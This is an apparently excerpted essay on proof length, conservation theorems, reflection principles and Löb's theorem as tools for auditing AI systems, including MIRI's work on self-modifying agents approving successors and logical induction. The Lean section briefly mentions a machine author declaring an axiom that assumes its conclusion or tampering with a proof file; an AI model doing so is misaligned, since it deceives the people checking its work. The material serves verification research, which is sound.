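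The argument is also hard to apply to AI systems because it concerns what someone ought to believe, while a system's behavior depends on what it does believe. Levy opens with the view that the axiom of choice is unacceptable because it implies the Banach–Tarski theorem, which says that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the same size. People who hold this view often still use the rest of set theory with confidence. That combination may be unjustified, but a language model trained on what people write could easily acquire it. If an overseer learns that a system doubts choice, this is at most a weak reason to suspect that the system also doubts the consistency of set theory. The overseer can find out more directly by including consistency statements in the class of concrete statements and asking the system about them.

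## Comparing the cost of reaching the same conclusions

Two theories can prove exactly the same concrete statements and still need proofs of very different lengths. This matters for any system that has to act by a deadline. Suppose two systems may carry out a plan only after proving that it is safe, and each system's theory can prove this. If the first system has a ten-page proof, but the shortest proof available to the second has more symbols than the universe has atoms, only the first will ever carry out the plan.

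Conservativeness does not prevent this. If T is conservative over B for some class of statements, a T-proof of any statement in that class can always be translated into a B-proof by listing all strings of symbols in order of length and stopping at the first B-proof of the statement. This search succeeds because conservativeness guarantees that a B-proof exists, but conservativeness does not limit the length of that proof. Le Houérou and Patey (2026), in *Largeness notions and polytime translation for ∀Σ⁰₃-consequences of RT²₂*, therefore ask how much longer the shortest B-proof is than the T-proof.

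### Measuring speed-up

The size of a proof is the number of symbols in it. The speed-up of T over B is *polynomial* if there is a fixed polynomial p such that whenever T proves a statement of the chosen class in n symbols, B proves it in at most p(n) symbols. It is *exponential* if some statements with T-proofs of size n need B-proofs of size about 2ⁿ. It is *non-elementary* if no stack of exponentials of fixed height, such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ, bounds the growth. The usual example of such growth is tower(n), a stack of n twos, defined by tower(0) = 1 and tower(n + 1) = 2 to the power tower(n).

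| n | n² | 2ⁿ | tower(n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 16 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 25 | 32 | a number with 19,729 digits |
| 6 | 36 | 64 | a number whose digit count has 19,728 digits |

Logicians usually ignore polynomial differences in proof size, because switching between standard proof systems can cause them. Kołodziejczyk, Wong and Yokoyama (2020), in *Ramsey's theorem for pairs, collection, and proof size*, observe that the speed-up for prominent conservation theorems of arithmetic is typically either at most polynomial or as large as the tower function. This pattern is based on known cases and has exceptions. Daoud and Pakhomov (2025), in *Speedup for Presburger Arithmetic*, report a doubly exponential speed-up between two natural ways of axiomatizing arithmetic with addition only.

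### When translation is cheap

Translating a proof adds little length when we can do it line by line, as in Gödel's argument about the axiom of choice and the generalized continuum hypothesis. Replacing each line of a proof with the same claim about the universe L makes the proof only polynomially longer, so a system that gives up both assumptions loses almost no speed in reasoning about programs.

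Conservation proofs that add new sets to a model need a subtler method, which Jeremy Avigad introduced in the 1990s. The base theory can express partial descriptions of the new sets and which claims about the enlarged model each description guarantees. The translation replaces each line of a proof with the claim that every such description guarantees that line. Avigad used this method to show that adding weak König's lemma to RCA₀ does not significantly shorten proofs of Π¹₁ statements.

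Kołodziejczyk and colleagues did the same for Ramsey's theorem for pairs. If a proof uses this theorem and weak König's lemma to establish a statement up to Π3, their procedure converts it into a proof in RCA₀. The procedure runs in polynomial time, and the new proof's size is polynomial in the size of the original.

Their method replaces infinite sets with finite sets that are "large" in the following sense. A finite set is ω-large if removing its smallest member m leaves at least m members. For example, {3, 5, 8, 9} is ω-large but {10, 11, 12} is not. A set is ω²-large if removing its smallest member m leaves a set that contains m ω-large sets, one after another. We define ω³-large sets from ω²-large ones in the same way, and so on. The minimum size grows quickly. Among runs of consecutive numbers that start at 3, the shortest ω²-large run ends at 38, and the shortest ω³-large run ends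 at a number with about 10³⁰ digits.

If we color each pair of elements from a large finite set red or blue, the set has a smaller subset whose pairs all have the same color. Kołodziejczyk and Yokoyama showed that every ω³⁰⁰ⁿ-large set has such a subset that is ωⁿ-large, so the exponent shrinks by a factor of at most 300.

The translation uses sets whose exponent lies beyond some initial segment I of the numbers that is closed under addition. Full induction would imply that I contains every number, but RCA₀ does not allow induction for the formula that defines I. If x lies beyond I, so does x/300. Otherwise some member of I would be at least x/300, and adding 300 copies of it would give a member of I at least as big as x. A proof can therefore apply Ramsey's theorem repeatedly and still have a large set after each application.

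In the 2023 proof by Le Houérou and colleagues that extended conservation to Π4 statements, each application of Ramsey's theorem used up exponentially much largeness. The initial segment I would therefore have to be closed under exponentiation, but the standard construction only guarantees closure under addition and multiplication. In February 2026 Le Houérou and Patey solved this with a new measure of largeness, for which a starting exponent of roughly 12n² + 12n is enough to leave an exponent of n. So Ramsey's theorem has at most polynomial speed-up over RCA₀ with the collection principle for Π4 statements too.

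### When translation is hopeless

How much Ramsey's theorem shortens proofs depends on the base theory. RCA₀\* is weaker than RCA₀: it assumes that 2ⁿ exists for every n, but allows induction only for checkable formulas. Adding Ramsey's theorem to RCA₀\* still proves no new statements up to Π3, but Kołodziejczyk and colleagues showed that the speed-up over RCA₀\* is non-elementary, even for Σ1 statements.

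Their examples are statements that the number tower(tower(tower(n))) exists. With Ramsey's theorem, these statements have proofs of size polynomial in n. Without it, if a proof of size s shows that some number has a checkable property, the smallest such number is at most about tower(tower(p(s))), where p is a fixed polynomial. So for a proof that tower(tower(tower(n))) exists, p(s) must be at least about tower(n). However, the *chain-antichain principle*, a statement about infinite partial orders that follows from Ramsey's theorem, gives no such speed-up over a weak base theory, according to *A non-speedup result for the chain-antichain principle over a weak base theory* (2025).

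In set theory, the best-known case is Gödel–Bernays set theory (GB), which adds *classes* to ZFC. Classes are collections that may be too big to be sets, such as the collection of all sets. GB proves the same statements about sets as ZFC, but some of its proofs are much shorter. Pudlák (1998) shows in *The Lengths of Proofs* that GB can prove in about n² symbols that no proof of up to tower(n) symbols derives a contradiction from ZFC, while ZFC needs at least tower(n)^ε symbols to prove the same statement, for some fixed ε above 0.

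The short proof starts from a property I of numbers that GB can define using classes. GB proves three things about it: 0 has I, x + 1 has I whenever x does, and if x has I, then no proof of up to x symbols derives a contradiction from ZFC. GB cannot conclude by induction that every number has I, because its induction does not cover definitions that refer to all classes. It can take a shortcut instead:

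1. Let k have the property J if adding 2ᵏ to any number with I gives another number with I.
2. 0 has J, because 2⁰ = 1.
3. If k has J, so does k + 1, because adding 2ᵏ⁺¹ is the same as adding 2ᵏ twice.
4. If k has J, then 2ᵏ has I, because 0 has I and 0 + 2ᵏ = 2ᵏ.

Since J also holds of 0 and passes from each number to the next, we can build another property from J in the same way. After n rounds, the last property holds of 1, so the one before it holds of 2, the one before that of 4, then 16, and so on back to I, which holds of tower(n). Careful phrasing keeps each definition from being twice as long as the last.

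ACA₀, which adds definable sets to PA, also has non-elementary speed-up over PA, although it proves no new arithmetical theorems. The conservation proof used all the definable sets together, and no single formula of arithmetic can describe them all, so proofs in ACA₀ can't be translated line by line into PA. Adding a new concept can also shorten proofs. Fischer (2014), in *Truth and Speed-Up*, found that adding "true" to PA gives no significant speed-up if the axioms state only that particular sentences are true exactly when they hold. Some theories with general rules for the truth of compound sentences do give a significant speed-up.

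In another case, adding induction shortens proofs more than adding principles about infinite sets. *On mathematical instrumentalism* (Caldon and Ignjatović, 2005) compares primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA) with IΣ₁, the theory of arithmetic that allows induction for Σ1 formulas. IΣ₁ has super-exponential speed-up over PRA. In the thesis *Fragments of First and Second-Order Arithmetic and Length of Proofs* (1990), Ignjatović had already found non-elementary speed-up for equations without variables, which PRA can settle by calculating. Strong principles about infinite sets from reverse mathematics add only polynomial speed-up over IΣ₁.

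Some of the PRA proofs that Sieg's procedure produces will be too long for anyone to check, which limits how much the procedure can reassure someone who doubts WKL₀. Someone who accepts RCA₀ can avoid this problem by using Avigad's translation.

An assumption that is not conservative shortens proofs of old theorems even more. If B contains Robinson arithmetic and does not prove ψ, no computable function limits the speed-up from adding ψ. For any statement φ, "ψ or φ" has a short proof from ψ. If a computable limit existed, we could decide whether B with "not ψ" proves φ by checking every B-proof of "ψ or φ" up to a known length. But no program can decide what a consistent theory with this much arithmetic proves. This result also applies to adding the continuum hypothesis to ZFC, but the theorems whose proofs get shorter there are statements of the form "the continuum hypothesis or φ", which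 are not concrete.

### Two agents with the same proof budget

Suppose agent A reasons in ZFC and agent B in GB. Plan n runs a program that searches all ZFC proofs of up to tower(n) symbols for a contradiction and opens a floodgate if it finds one. Each agent carries out the plan only if it can prove, in at most a billion symbols, that the gate will stay shut. Pudlák's theorem describes how the proofs' lengths grow with n but doesn't give exact lengths, so assume B's proof takes 1,000 × n² symbols and A's takes 1,000 × tower(n).

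| n | Size of B's proof | Size of A's proof | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9,000 | 16,000 | both |
| 4 | 16,000 | about 66 million | both |
| 5 | 25,000 | a number with 19,732 digits | only B |
| 1,000 | 1 billion | unimaginably larger | only B |
| 1,001 | just over 1 billion | larger still | neither |

The agents diverge at n = 5, where B's proof uses only a forty-thousandth of the budget. A's proof would not fit even if its budget were a trillion times larger. The result doesn't depend much on the invented numbers. If A's proof took 1,000 times the hundredth root of tower(n), plan 5 would still need about 10²⁰⁰ symbols.

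Someone who tested the agents only on plans 1 to 4 would see no difference. The agents would also behave the same if their rule were to carry out every plan they had not proved dangerous, because both would then carry out all the plans, assuming ZFC is consistent.

Agent A does have a short proof that a ZFC proof of safety exists. If ZFC is inconsistent, it proves everything, including that the gate stays shut. If it is consistent, checking every possible proof up to the limit finds no contradiction, and a record of that check is itself a proof that the gate stays shut. Pudlák shows that the number of symbols needed to write this argument in ZFC grows only with the logarithm of n. But to act on the short proof, A would have to infer that the gate stays shut from the fact that ZFC proves it.

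### What happens on ordinary problems

The floodgate example is contrived, as are most known examples. A speed-up theorem shows that some statements have much shorter proofs in the stronger theory, but not that a system will ever need to prove one of them. Pudlák noted that logicians could prove lower bounds on proof length only for artificial statements, or for natural ones in very weak systems. It seemed to him a very distant goal to show that a famous theorem, such as the four color theorem, has no short proof in ordinary set theory. *On the Alleged Simplicity of Impure Proof*, by Arana, concludes that the evidence from proof theory does not support the view that proofs using remote or abstract ideas are generally simpler.

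*Some more curious inferences* (Ketland, 2005) discusses an inference that the logician George Boolos published in 1987. Its premises define a function f that grows extremely fast, and say that the number 1 has a property D and that whenever a number has D, so does the next. The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has D. Using sets of numbers, we can prove this in less than a page by showing that applying f to numbers we can reach from 1 by repeatedly adding 1 always gives another such number. A computer-checked version, *Boolos Curious Inference*, uses fourteen lemmas. A proof in first-order logic without sets has to reach f(5, 5) one number at a time, and Boolos estimated that the number of symbols this takes is larger than an exponential tower of over 64,000 twos.

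Ketland's own example is more ordinary. If 100 people each live in one of 99 houses, at least two of them share a house. A proof using sets and functions takes a few lines. Ketland estimates that a first-order proof without numbers or sets would probably need more than 100 million symbols, which a computer could handle but a person could not.

Proofs that grow only polynomially can also be too long to be practical. In 1987 Samuel Buss showed that propositional proofs of the principle behind this example grow polynomially, but Ketland cites an estimated upper limit of n²⁰, which is 10⁴⁰ when n is 100. To judge whether speed-up will matter for a particular system, an auditor should therefore compare proof lengths on a sample of the tasks the system will face.

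### A tool for speed, or more than that

*Mathematical instrumentalism* is the view that abstract mathematics is only a tool for reaching concrete conclusions, much as Hilbert regarded ideal statements. On this view, a conservative assumption that one system has and another lacks only helps the first reach the same concrete conclusions faster. This description fits well when the speed-up is polynomial, because we can find a proof using infinite sets, translate it into the base theory, check the translation and discard the original.

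Ketland argues that the view fails when the translation is too long to write. Someone who denies that numbers and sets exist still wants to call Boolos's inference valid, but can give no acceptable reason for believing that it is. The proof without sets is "practically impossible" to write, so the proof with sets is the only evidence anyone has. For predicting behavior, this difference in length matters more than whether sets exist. Training a system to give up such an assumption would never make it prove a conflicting concrete claim, but could leave it unable to reach conclusions it used to reach easily.

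An instrumentalist can answer that nobody needs to write out the long proof. If we prove the conservation theorem once, by methods the doubter accepts, each short abstract proof then shows that a long concrete one exists. I think this is the best reply, but it puts the instrumentalist in agent A's position, because knowing that the base theory proves a statement helps only someone who is willing to believe what that theory proves.

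## Checking whether a system trusts what its theory proves

In the floodgate example, agent A has a short proof that ZFC proves the gate will stay shut. To act on it, A must also believe that what ZFC proves is true. Logicians call this kind of assumption a *reflection principle*. A system can use all of a theory's axioms and rules without one. Whether it has one affects which proofs it acts on and which other systems it lets act in its place.

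### Burgess's objection

In the 1980s Simpson suggested that theorems such as the conservation of WKL₀ over PRA partly achieve Hilbert's aim. The philosopher William Tait had argued that PRA proves exactly the Π1 statements that a finitist, who accepts only finitary mathematics, can prove. If so, Sieg's procedure turns every WKL₀ proof of such a statement into a proof that the finitist accepts. PRA can prove that the procedure always works.

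Burgess objected in *On the outside looking in* (2010), and Eastaugh sets out the argument. Suppose someone proves a Π1 statement φ in WKL₀. The finitist runs Sieg's procedure, checks that the resulting proof uses only axioms of PRA, and accepts φ. To trust WKL₀ as a whole, the finitist would need to know in advance, for every Π1 statement φ, that

Prov_WKL₀(φ) → φ,

where Prov_WKL₀(φ) means that there is a WKL₀ proof of φ. The conservation theorem gives only

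Prov_WKL₀(φ) → Prov_PRA(φ).

To get from there to φ, the finitist needs the reflection principle for PRA itself, Prov_PRA(φ) → φ.

PRA cannot prove every instance of this. If φ is 0 = 1, the instance is "if PRA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since PRA proves that 0 is not 1, the instance implies that PRA does not prove 0 = 1, which means that PRA is consistent. If PRA is consistent, the "if" part is false and the instance holds trivially. The instance is therefore equivalent to the consistency of PRA. By Gödel's second theorem, PRA cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove this instance.

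The finitist can therefore rely on WKL₀ for one theorem at a time, but not in general. That is enough for someone who only uses WKL₀ to find proofs. Simpson (1999), in the mailing-list post *finitist prejudices*, denied to fellow logicians that writing down conservative extensions of PRA commits anyone to uncountable sets.

### From each proof to all proofs

For any particular string of symbols s, Peano arithmetic (PA) proves "if s is a PA proof of φ, then φ". If s is not a proof of φ, PA can establish that by checking s, and if s is a proof of φ, then PA proves φ. Either way, the conditional follows. General trust requires a single statement covering all strings, "if there is a PA proof of φ, then φ", and for some φ, PA cannot prove it.

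Łełyk and Nicolai argue in *A Theory of Implicit Commitment for Mathematical Theories* that anyone with good reason to believe PA is also committed to this general statement. They assume first that believing a theory commits us to any other theory whose proofs a simple procedure can convert into proofs in the original theory. They assume second that if we can show, using only a weak theory of symbols, that every instance of a general claim is an axiom, we are committed to the claim. The first assumption lets us add "if s is a proof of φ, then φ" to PA as an axiom for each string s, because a simple procedure turns any proof that uses these axioms into an ordinary PA proof. Every instance of the general statement is then an axiom, so the second assumption commits us to the statement itself.

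The philosopher Walter Dean disagrees. He argues that a finitist's reasons for accepting a theory can be coherent without obliging them to accept anything the theory leaves unproved. Like Levy's argument about choice, this dispute is about what a reasoner ought to believe. An AI system will take the extra step only if its designers or its training gave it a way to.

### Löb's theorem

A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 rules out giving a theory its own reflection principle as an axiom. Let T be a theory with enough arithmetic, whose axioms a program can list. If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ. So if T doesn't prove a statement, it also can't prove that its own proof of that statement would be reliable.

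This follows from Gödel's second theorem. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", and let U be T with the added axiom "not φ".

1. U proves that T does not prove φ, since otherwise φ would be true.
2. If U were inconsistent, "not φ" would lead to a contradiction in T, so T would prove φ. U can prove this too, and therefore proves that U is consistent.
3. By Gödel's theorem, a theory that proves its own consistency is inconsistent, so U is inconsistent.
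4. T therefore proves φ.

A theory with its own reflection principle for all statements would therefore prove everything, including 0 = 1. If a theory T is true, we can safely add T's reflection principle to it, but the new theory lacks a reflection principle for itself. The addition is not conservative, because the new theory proves that T is consistent.

A weaker form of trust is a rule that lets T infer φ once it has proved "T proves φ". If T proves only true Σ1 statements, the rule adds no theorems, because "T proves φ" is a Σ1 statement and so a T-proof of φ already exists. Rohit Parikh showed in 1971 that the rule can still make proofs enormously shorter. With it, agent A could carry out plan 5 of the floodgate example, which it could not do by writing out the full proof. Two systems with the same axioms and theorems can therefore act differently if only one has the rule. An auditor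 can test for the rule by giving a system a short proof that a long safety proof exists and seeing whether the system acts.

### Approving a successor

The rule does not help an agent that must decide in advance whether to trust another reasoner. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studied agents that build successors that share their standards. They used the term *Löbian obstacle* for the difficulty these agents face.

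*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a simple model in which an agent has a default action, such as doing nothing. An untrusted component suggests alternatives, each with a proof that it is at least as good as the default. The agent takes a suggested action only if it verifies the proof. The agent may also consider replacing itself with a successor built the same way.

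Suppose the agent reasons in RCA₀ and the successor in WKL₀, which is stronger but conservative for statements about programs. Suppose also that each takes a suggested action only with a proof that it is safe, meaning that a certain machine never enters the bad state. The agent might argue as follows:

1. In every situation, the successor either takes the safe default or has a WKL₀ proof that its action is safe. The agent can verify this by reading the successor's code.
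2. If WKL₀ proves that an action is safe, so does RCA₀. This is the conservation theorem, which RCA₀ can prove.
3. If RCA₀ proves that an action is safe, it is safe.

The agent cannot prove the third step in general, because that step is the reflection principle for its own theory. By Löb's theorem, it could prove the step only if it could already prove every possible action safe. The same step fails when the successor is an exact copy of the agent, so the successor's stronger theory does not cause the failure. Because the stronger theory is conservative, trusting the successor is no harder than trusting a copy.

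The agent can still check proofs one at a time. The successor submits each WKL₀ proof, and the agent translates it into RCA₀, which makes it only polynomially longer, and checks the result. But then the agent has to take part in every decision. It also can't work out all the successor's decisions beforehand. MIRI's *New report* (2015), summarizing a later paper by Fallenstein and Soares, explains that an agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. Fallenstein and Soares call reasoning about such a successor in general terms *Vingean reflection*.

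Too much trust causes a different problem. Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. It reasons that if it waits, at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. Either way the button gets pressed, so it can wait. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the agent never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the *procrastination paradox*. An agent that reasons in ZFC cannot approve waiting, so it presses the button.

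### Partial remedies and their costs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered a series of theories that starts with T₀ = ZFC, where each Tₙ₊₁ adds the reflection principle for Tₙ. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses the weaker theory T₆, and so on down to T₀. After seven replacements, the agent uses T₀ and can't approve another successor this way. Each replacement also loses concrete conclusions, because Tₙ₊₁ proves that Tₙ is consistent, which Tₙ cannot prove itself.

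Another remedy allows an unlimited number of replacements. Fallenstein and Soares report an infinite sequence of theories, all of which prove only true statements, in which each theory proves that the next is reliable about Π1 statements. This guarantee covers goals such as "the system never destroys the world". It does not cover "someone eventually presses the button", which is Σ1, so an agent cannot use the guarantee to justify putting off the press forever. They extend the method to agents that add up rewards over time, giving later rewards less weight, because such an agent can express the comparison it needs as a Π1 statement.

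*Vingean Reflection*, a post on open problems in this research, reports two further constructions that avoid both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. One of them, "parametric polymorphism", adds an unspecified number κ to the theory. If a successor proves something about κ, the agent may rely on the same claim about κ − 1. The post still raises the concern of how an agent can trust itself as naturally as people do.

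Designers can also exempt part of the system from replacement. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about research on such agents, preferred to assume a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm, while everything else could become very capable. The fixed part then never has to approve its own replacement, but it also cannot improve.

A sound argument for trusting the next successor may not carry over to later ones. Demski points out in *Understanding Trust* that every property used in such an argument must also persist from one successor to the next. For example, if the agent approves a successor partly because it keeps an honest record of its proofs, that successor must also require honest records from its own successor.

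*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* disputes that the obstacle is a real problem. Its proposal relies on the agent holding a belief about what the formal symbols mean without adding that belief to its axioms. A commenter objected that the original proofs still seem to hold, and asked how the belief would affect the agent's decisions. The question matters because the belief cannot help the agent approve anything unless the agent's rule for acting uses it.

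### Do real systems face this problem?

No widely used AI system decides what to do by searching for formal proofs. In its summary, MIRI concedes that real agents are unlikely to base their behavior entirely on proofs, but defends the proof-based model as the best one then available for abstract reasoning. When the foundation Open Philanthropy asked experts to assess some of MIRI's papers, one reviewer expected real agents to rely on rules of thumb and use logic only when it helps. Another thought the problem would probably not arise for reasoners who judge their own reliability from the kinds of evidence people use.

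Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, largely agreed with the second reviewer, noting that people more or less trust themselves most of the time. But Soares also argued that a rule of thumb that approximates a method that does not work probably won't work well either. A system mentioned by Fallenstein and Soares provides some evidence for this. It used probabilities instead of proofs to get around the Löbian obstacle, but turned out to have the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, finds the obstacle in the most popular logics of knowledge and belief, and gives two sets of axioms that avoid it.

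The problem matters most where designers want near certainty about a piece of code. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin argues that progress in program verification and language models makes it worth requiring a proof for each change a program makes to itself. A checker could then approve each change separately, as the finitist does with proofs in WKL₀, but it would need one of the remedies above to approve a new checker.

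### Degrees of belief

Most systems have to act on statements that they have neither proved nor disproved. Two systems with exactly the same theorems can give such a statement different probabilities, even if both have unlimited time to think. Take the program that searches for a contradiction in ZFC. If ZFC proves no false Σ1 statements, it does not settle whether the program runs forever, and neither the continuum hypothesis nor its negation changes this. So all four combinations in the following table are consistent with ZFC, and the laws of probability allow any weights that add up to 100%. These are invented:

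| | The search runs forever | The search finds a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| The continuum hypothesis is true | 49% | 1% |
| The continuum hypothesis is false | 35% | 15% |

If a system starts with these weights and then accepts the hypothesis, it assigns a probability of 49/50, or 98%, to the search running forever. If it rejects the hypothesis, it assigns 35/50, or 70%. A system that acts only when it is at least 90% sure will therefore act in the first case and not in the second, even though the hypothesis adds no theorems about programs. Set theory gives no reason to link the two questions in this way, but a system that learned from human writing might link them if people who accept the hypothesis also tend to write more confidently about consistency.

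Real systems also lack the time to find every proof. Standard probability theory gives every provable statement a probability of 1, however long the proof. Soares observes that a useful theory for limited reasoners has to relax this requirement while still assigning sensible probabilities. For example, someone who has seen many digits of π but cannot compute a much later one should consider 5 and 3 equally likely for that digit.

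In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI proposed *logical induction* as such a theory. It treats probabilities as prices in a market. Each day the method sets prices for shares in statements, and a share pays out 1 if its statement is true. The prices must be set so that no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The price of each statement therefore settles over time, to 1 if the system's theory proves the statement and to 0 if the theory disproves it.

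Prices can also rise long before a proof could be produced. Suppose a logical inductor works from ZFC, and ZFC is consistent. ZFC then proves that each floodgate plan is safe, but the proofs soon become too long to write out. If the price of "plan n is safe" on day n did not approach 1, a trader could make unlimited profits by buying those shares. An agent that acts at 99% confidence would therefore eventually carry out every new plan without a full proof. But the theorem gives no bound on when this begins, so it guarantees nothing about plan 5 on day 5.

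Logical induction also gives a limited form of self-trust. Roughly, if an inductor learned that it would later give a statement a probability of at least 90%, it would now give that statement a probability of at least about 90%. This holds only in the long run, and only for later stages of the same process, not for a successor of a different design.

If the theory leaves a Π1 statement open, the probability that a logical inductor assigns to it converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, and two inductors that work from the same theory may converge to different values. For example, an inductor that works from ZFC never becomes certain that ZFC is consistent, even if it is. Inductors that work from rival conservative extensions eventually agree on every concrete statement that the base theory decides, but may disagree permanently about the rest.

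### Checking the axioms of a machine-written proof

When a system does supply a formal proof, a reader can find out what it depends on. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a small program, the kernel, checks step by step. The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom that the proof uses, including those used by the library theorems it relies on. Ordinary mathematical proofs usually list some or all of these:

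- `propext`, which makes equivalent statements equal;
- `Quot.sound`, which lets us treat related objects as equal by grouping them together;
- `Classical.choice`, which picks a member from any nonempty collection and also yields the principle that every statement is either true or false.

Any other entry needs an explanation. `sorryAx` means the proof has a gap. Some proofs use an axiom that trusts the result of compiled code, which the kernel has not checked. An author, human or machine, may have declared an axiom that assumes the conclusion. The reader should check that the formal statement and its definitions mean what they appear to mean. If the author might have tampered with the file, the reader should also rerun the proof in a separate checker.

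The list omits the rules built into Lean, which are powerful. In 2019 Mario Carneiro showed that the version of Lean then in use, with these three axioms, is consistent exactly when ZFC remains consistent after we add, for every n, the axiom that there are at least n inaccessible cardinals. What a reader with weaker assumptions may conclude depends on the form of the theorem:

| Theorem | What the reader must believe about Lean's rules and the listed axioms |
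|---|---|
| Checkable: "it outputs 7 within a million steps" | nothing, if the reader can run the program |
| Π1: "it never enters the bad state" | that they are consistent |
| Σ1: "it halts" | that they prove no false Σ1 statement, unless the reader sees it halt |
| Π2: "it halts on every input" | that they prove no false Σ1 statement |

For a Π1 theorem, a reader who accepts only PA can prove the conditional "if Lean's rules and the listed axioms are consistent, the machine never enters the bad state". The proof is Hilbert's argument about Fermat's claim, carried out in PA. To accept the conclusion without the condition, the reader needs either a reason to believe that the rules and axioms are consistent or a proof that uses only PA.

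A reader who accepts ZF with inaccessible cardinals and doubts only choice can accept the theorem about the machine even if `Classical.choice` is on the list. Carneiro's work gives a way to translate the Lean proof into set theory, and inaccessible cardinals remain inaccessible in Gödel's universe L, so the argument that removes choice from proofs about numbers still works.

An empty axiom list can mislead in the opposite direction. Even without any listed axioms, Lean's rules allow definitions of sets of numbers that refer to all such sets, and can prove that PA is consistent. So a reader who accepts only PA still needs the conditional even when Lean reports that a proof uses no axioms.

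## Checking whether goals and decision rules depend on the disputed assumption

Two systems can assign the same probability to every concrete statement and still act differently, because their actions also depend on their goals and on the rule that turns forecasts and goals into a choice. A disputed assumption can affect either.

### When two agents must choose alike

Suppose an agent has a list of options. For each option a and each concrete outcome o, it has a probability P(o | a), which is how likely o is if it takes a. It also has a *utility* u(o), a number for how good o is. The most common decision rule is to work out each option's expected utility,

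EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o),

where the sum runs over all the outcomes, and to take the option with the highest total.

Two agents make the same choice if they have:

1. the same options;
2. the same probabilities of concrete outcomes given each option;
3. the same utilities over those outcomes;
4. the same decision rule, including how it breaks ties, and the rule uses nothing except the items above.

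Each product P(o | a) × u(o) is the same for both agents, so each option has the same expected utility (EU) for both, and the same option ranks highest. Any other rule that meets the fourth condition also gets the same inputs from both agents, so it gives the same result. Beliefs about infinite sets or consciousness don't affect the result because they aren't part of the calculation. The utilities don't have to match exactly. If one agent's utilities are 2u + 5, its expected utilities are 2EU + 5, which puts the options in the same order.

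The hard part is finding out whether the conditions hold, since many goals refer to things that are not concrete outcomes. Let h stand for an abstract fact, such as whether a certain program feels anything, and let v(o, h) be the value of outcome o if h is the case. The utility of the concrete outcome is then an average over what the agent believes about h:

u(o) = Σ P(h | o) × v(o, h).

Two agents with the same v and different beliefs about h can therefore have different utilities over concrete outcomes. Their disagreement is sure to be harmless if v does not depend on h, or if h adds the same expected amount to every option.

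### Two theories of consciousness

*Integrated information theory* holds that a system is conscious to the extent that its physical parts affect one another as a whole, measured by a quantity called Φ. *Functionalism* holds that consciousness depends on what a system's internal states do, whatever the system is made of. In *Consciousness* (2014), the neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch conclude that under integrated information theory, a digital computer would experience next to nothing, even if it behaved exactly as we do or ran a faithful simulation of a human brain. A functionalist would expect the simulation to be about as conscious as the brain.

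Watching what a program does cannot show whether the theory counts it as conscious. In a *feed-forward* network, signals travel in only one direction, so its Φ is zero and the theory counts it as unconscious. But *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) points out that a feed-forward network can carry out any input-output function, so for any network with feedback loops, there is a feed-forward network that gives the same outputs.

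The two theories can still make different predictions in experiments on people. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, writes that researchers are now testing integrated information theory's prediction that neurons can contribute to experience even when they are not firing. However, Albantakis holds that we can validate such theories only in healthy adults who can report their experiences. Applying whichever theory the experiments favor to a computer program would still be an extrapolation.

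Suppose an agent's only goal is to reduce suffering. It runs the training for a crisis helpline and could have volunteers practice on a language model that plays callers in despair. It forecasts that the practice will spare real callers 1,000 hours of suffering, but that if the model feels despair, the sessions will also cause 10,000 hours of suffering. If p is the probability that the model feels despair, the expected net reduction in suffering is 1,000 − 10,000p hours.

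| Probability that the model suffers | Expected hours of suffering spared | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | practice |
| 2% | 800 | practice |
| 10% | 0 | either |
| 57% | −4,700 | no practice |
| 100% | −9,000 | no practice |

Two versions of this agent could make opposite choices even if they agree on exactly what the model will say and how it will affect callers. Both also believe that suffering is bad. An auditor who tested them only on tasks that involve no other programs would see no difference.

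The 2% and 57% come from *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which combined evidence about 2024 language models under several stances on what consciousness requires. Every stance started from a probability of 1/6 and used the same evidence. The median result was 2% on the stance that looks for similarity to living things and 57% on the one that looks for cognitive complexity. The paper warns against taking these values too seriously, because the starting point was largely arbitrary. It puts more weight on whether the evidence raised or lowered the probability, which also depended on the stance. The probability rose on four stances and fell on the others.

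A conscious model would not necessarily suffer, so the right p for the helpline is probably lower than these figures. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) proposes shifting attention from whether an AI is conscious to *valence*, which is whether its experiences are good or bad for it. According to the paper, treating feeling systems as unfeeling could cause suffering on an industrial scale, while protecting systems that feel nothing wastes resources that could have helped beings that do feel.

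A very small probability can change a decision if the scale is large enough. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) reports an argument by Jeff Sebo and Robert Long that a chance of about 1 in 1,000 warrants moral consideration when the potential harm is severe. In the helpline example, a chance that small takes only 10 hours off the total. If the sessions contained 10 million hours of acted despair and helped callers no more than before, the same chance would take off 10,000 hours and reverse the choice. An agent may have to rely on such guesses, since *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that we may always be uncertain whether AI systems have wellbeing.

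### When a goal's terms drop out of the model

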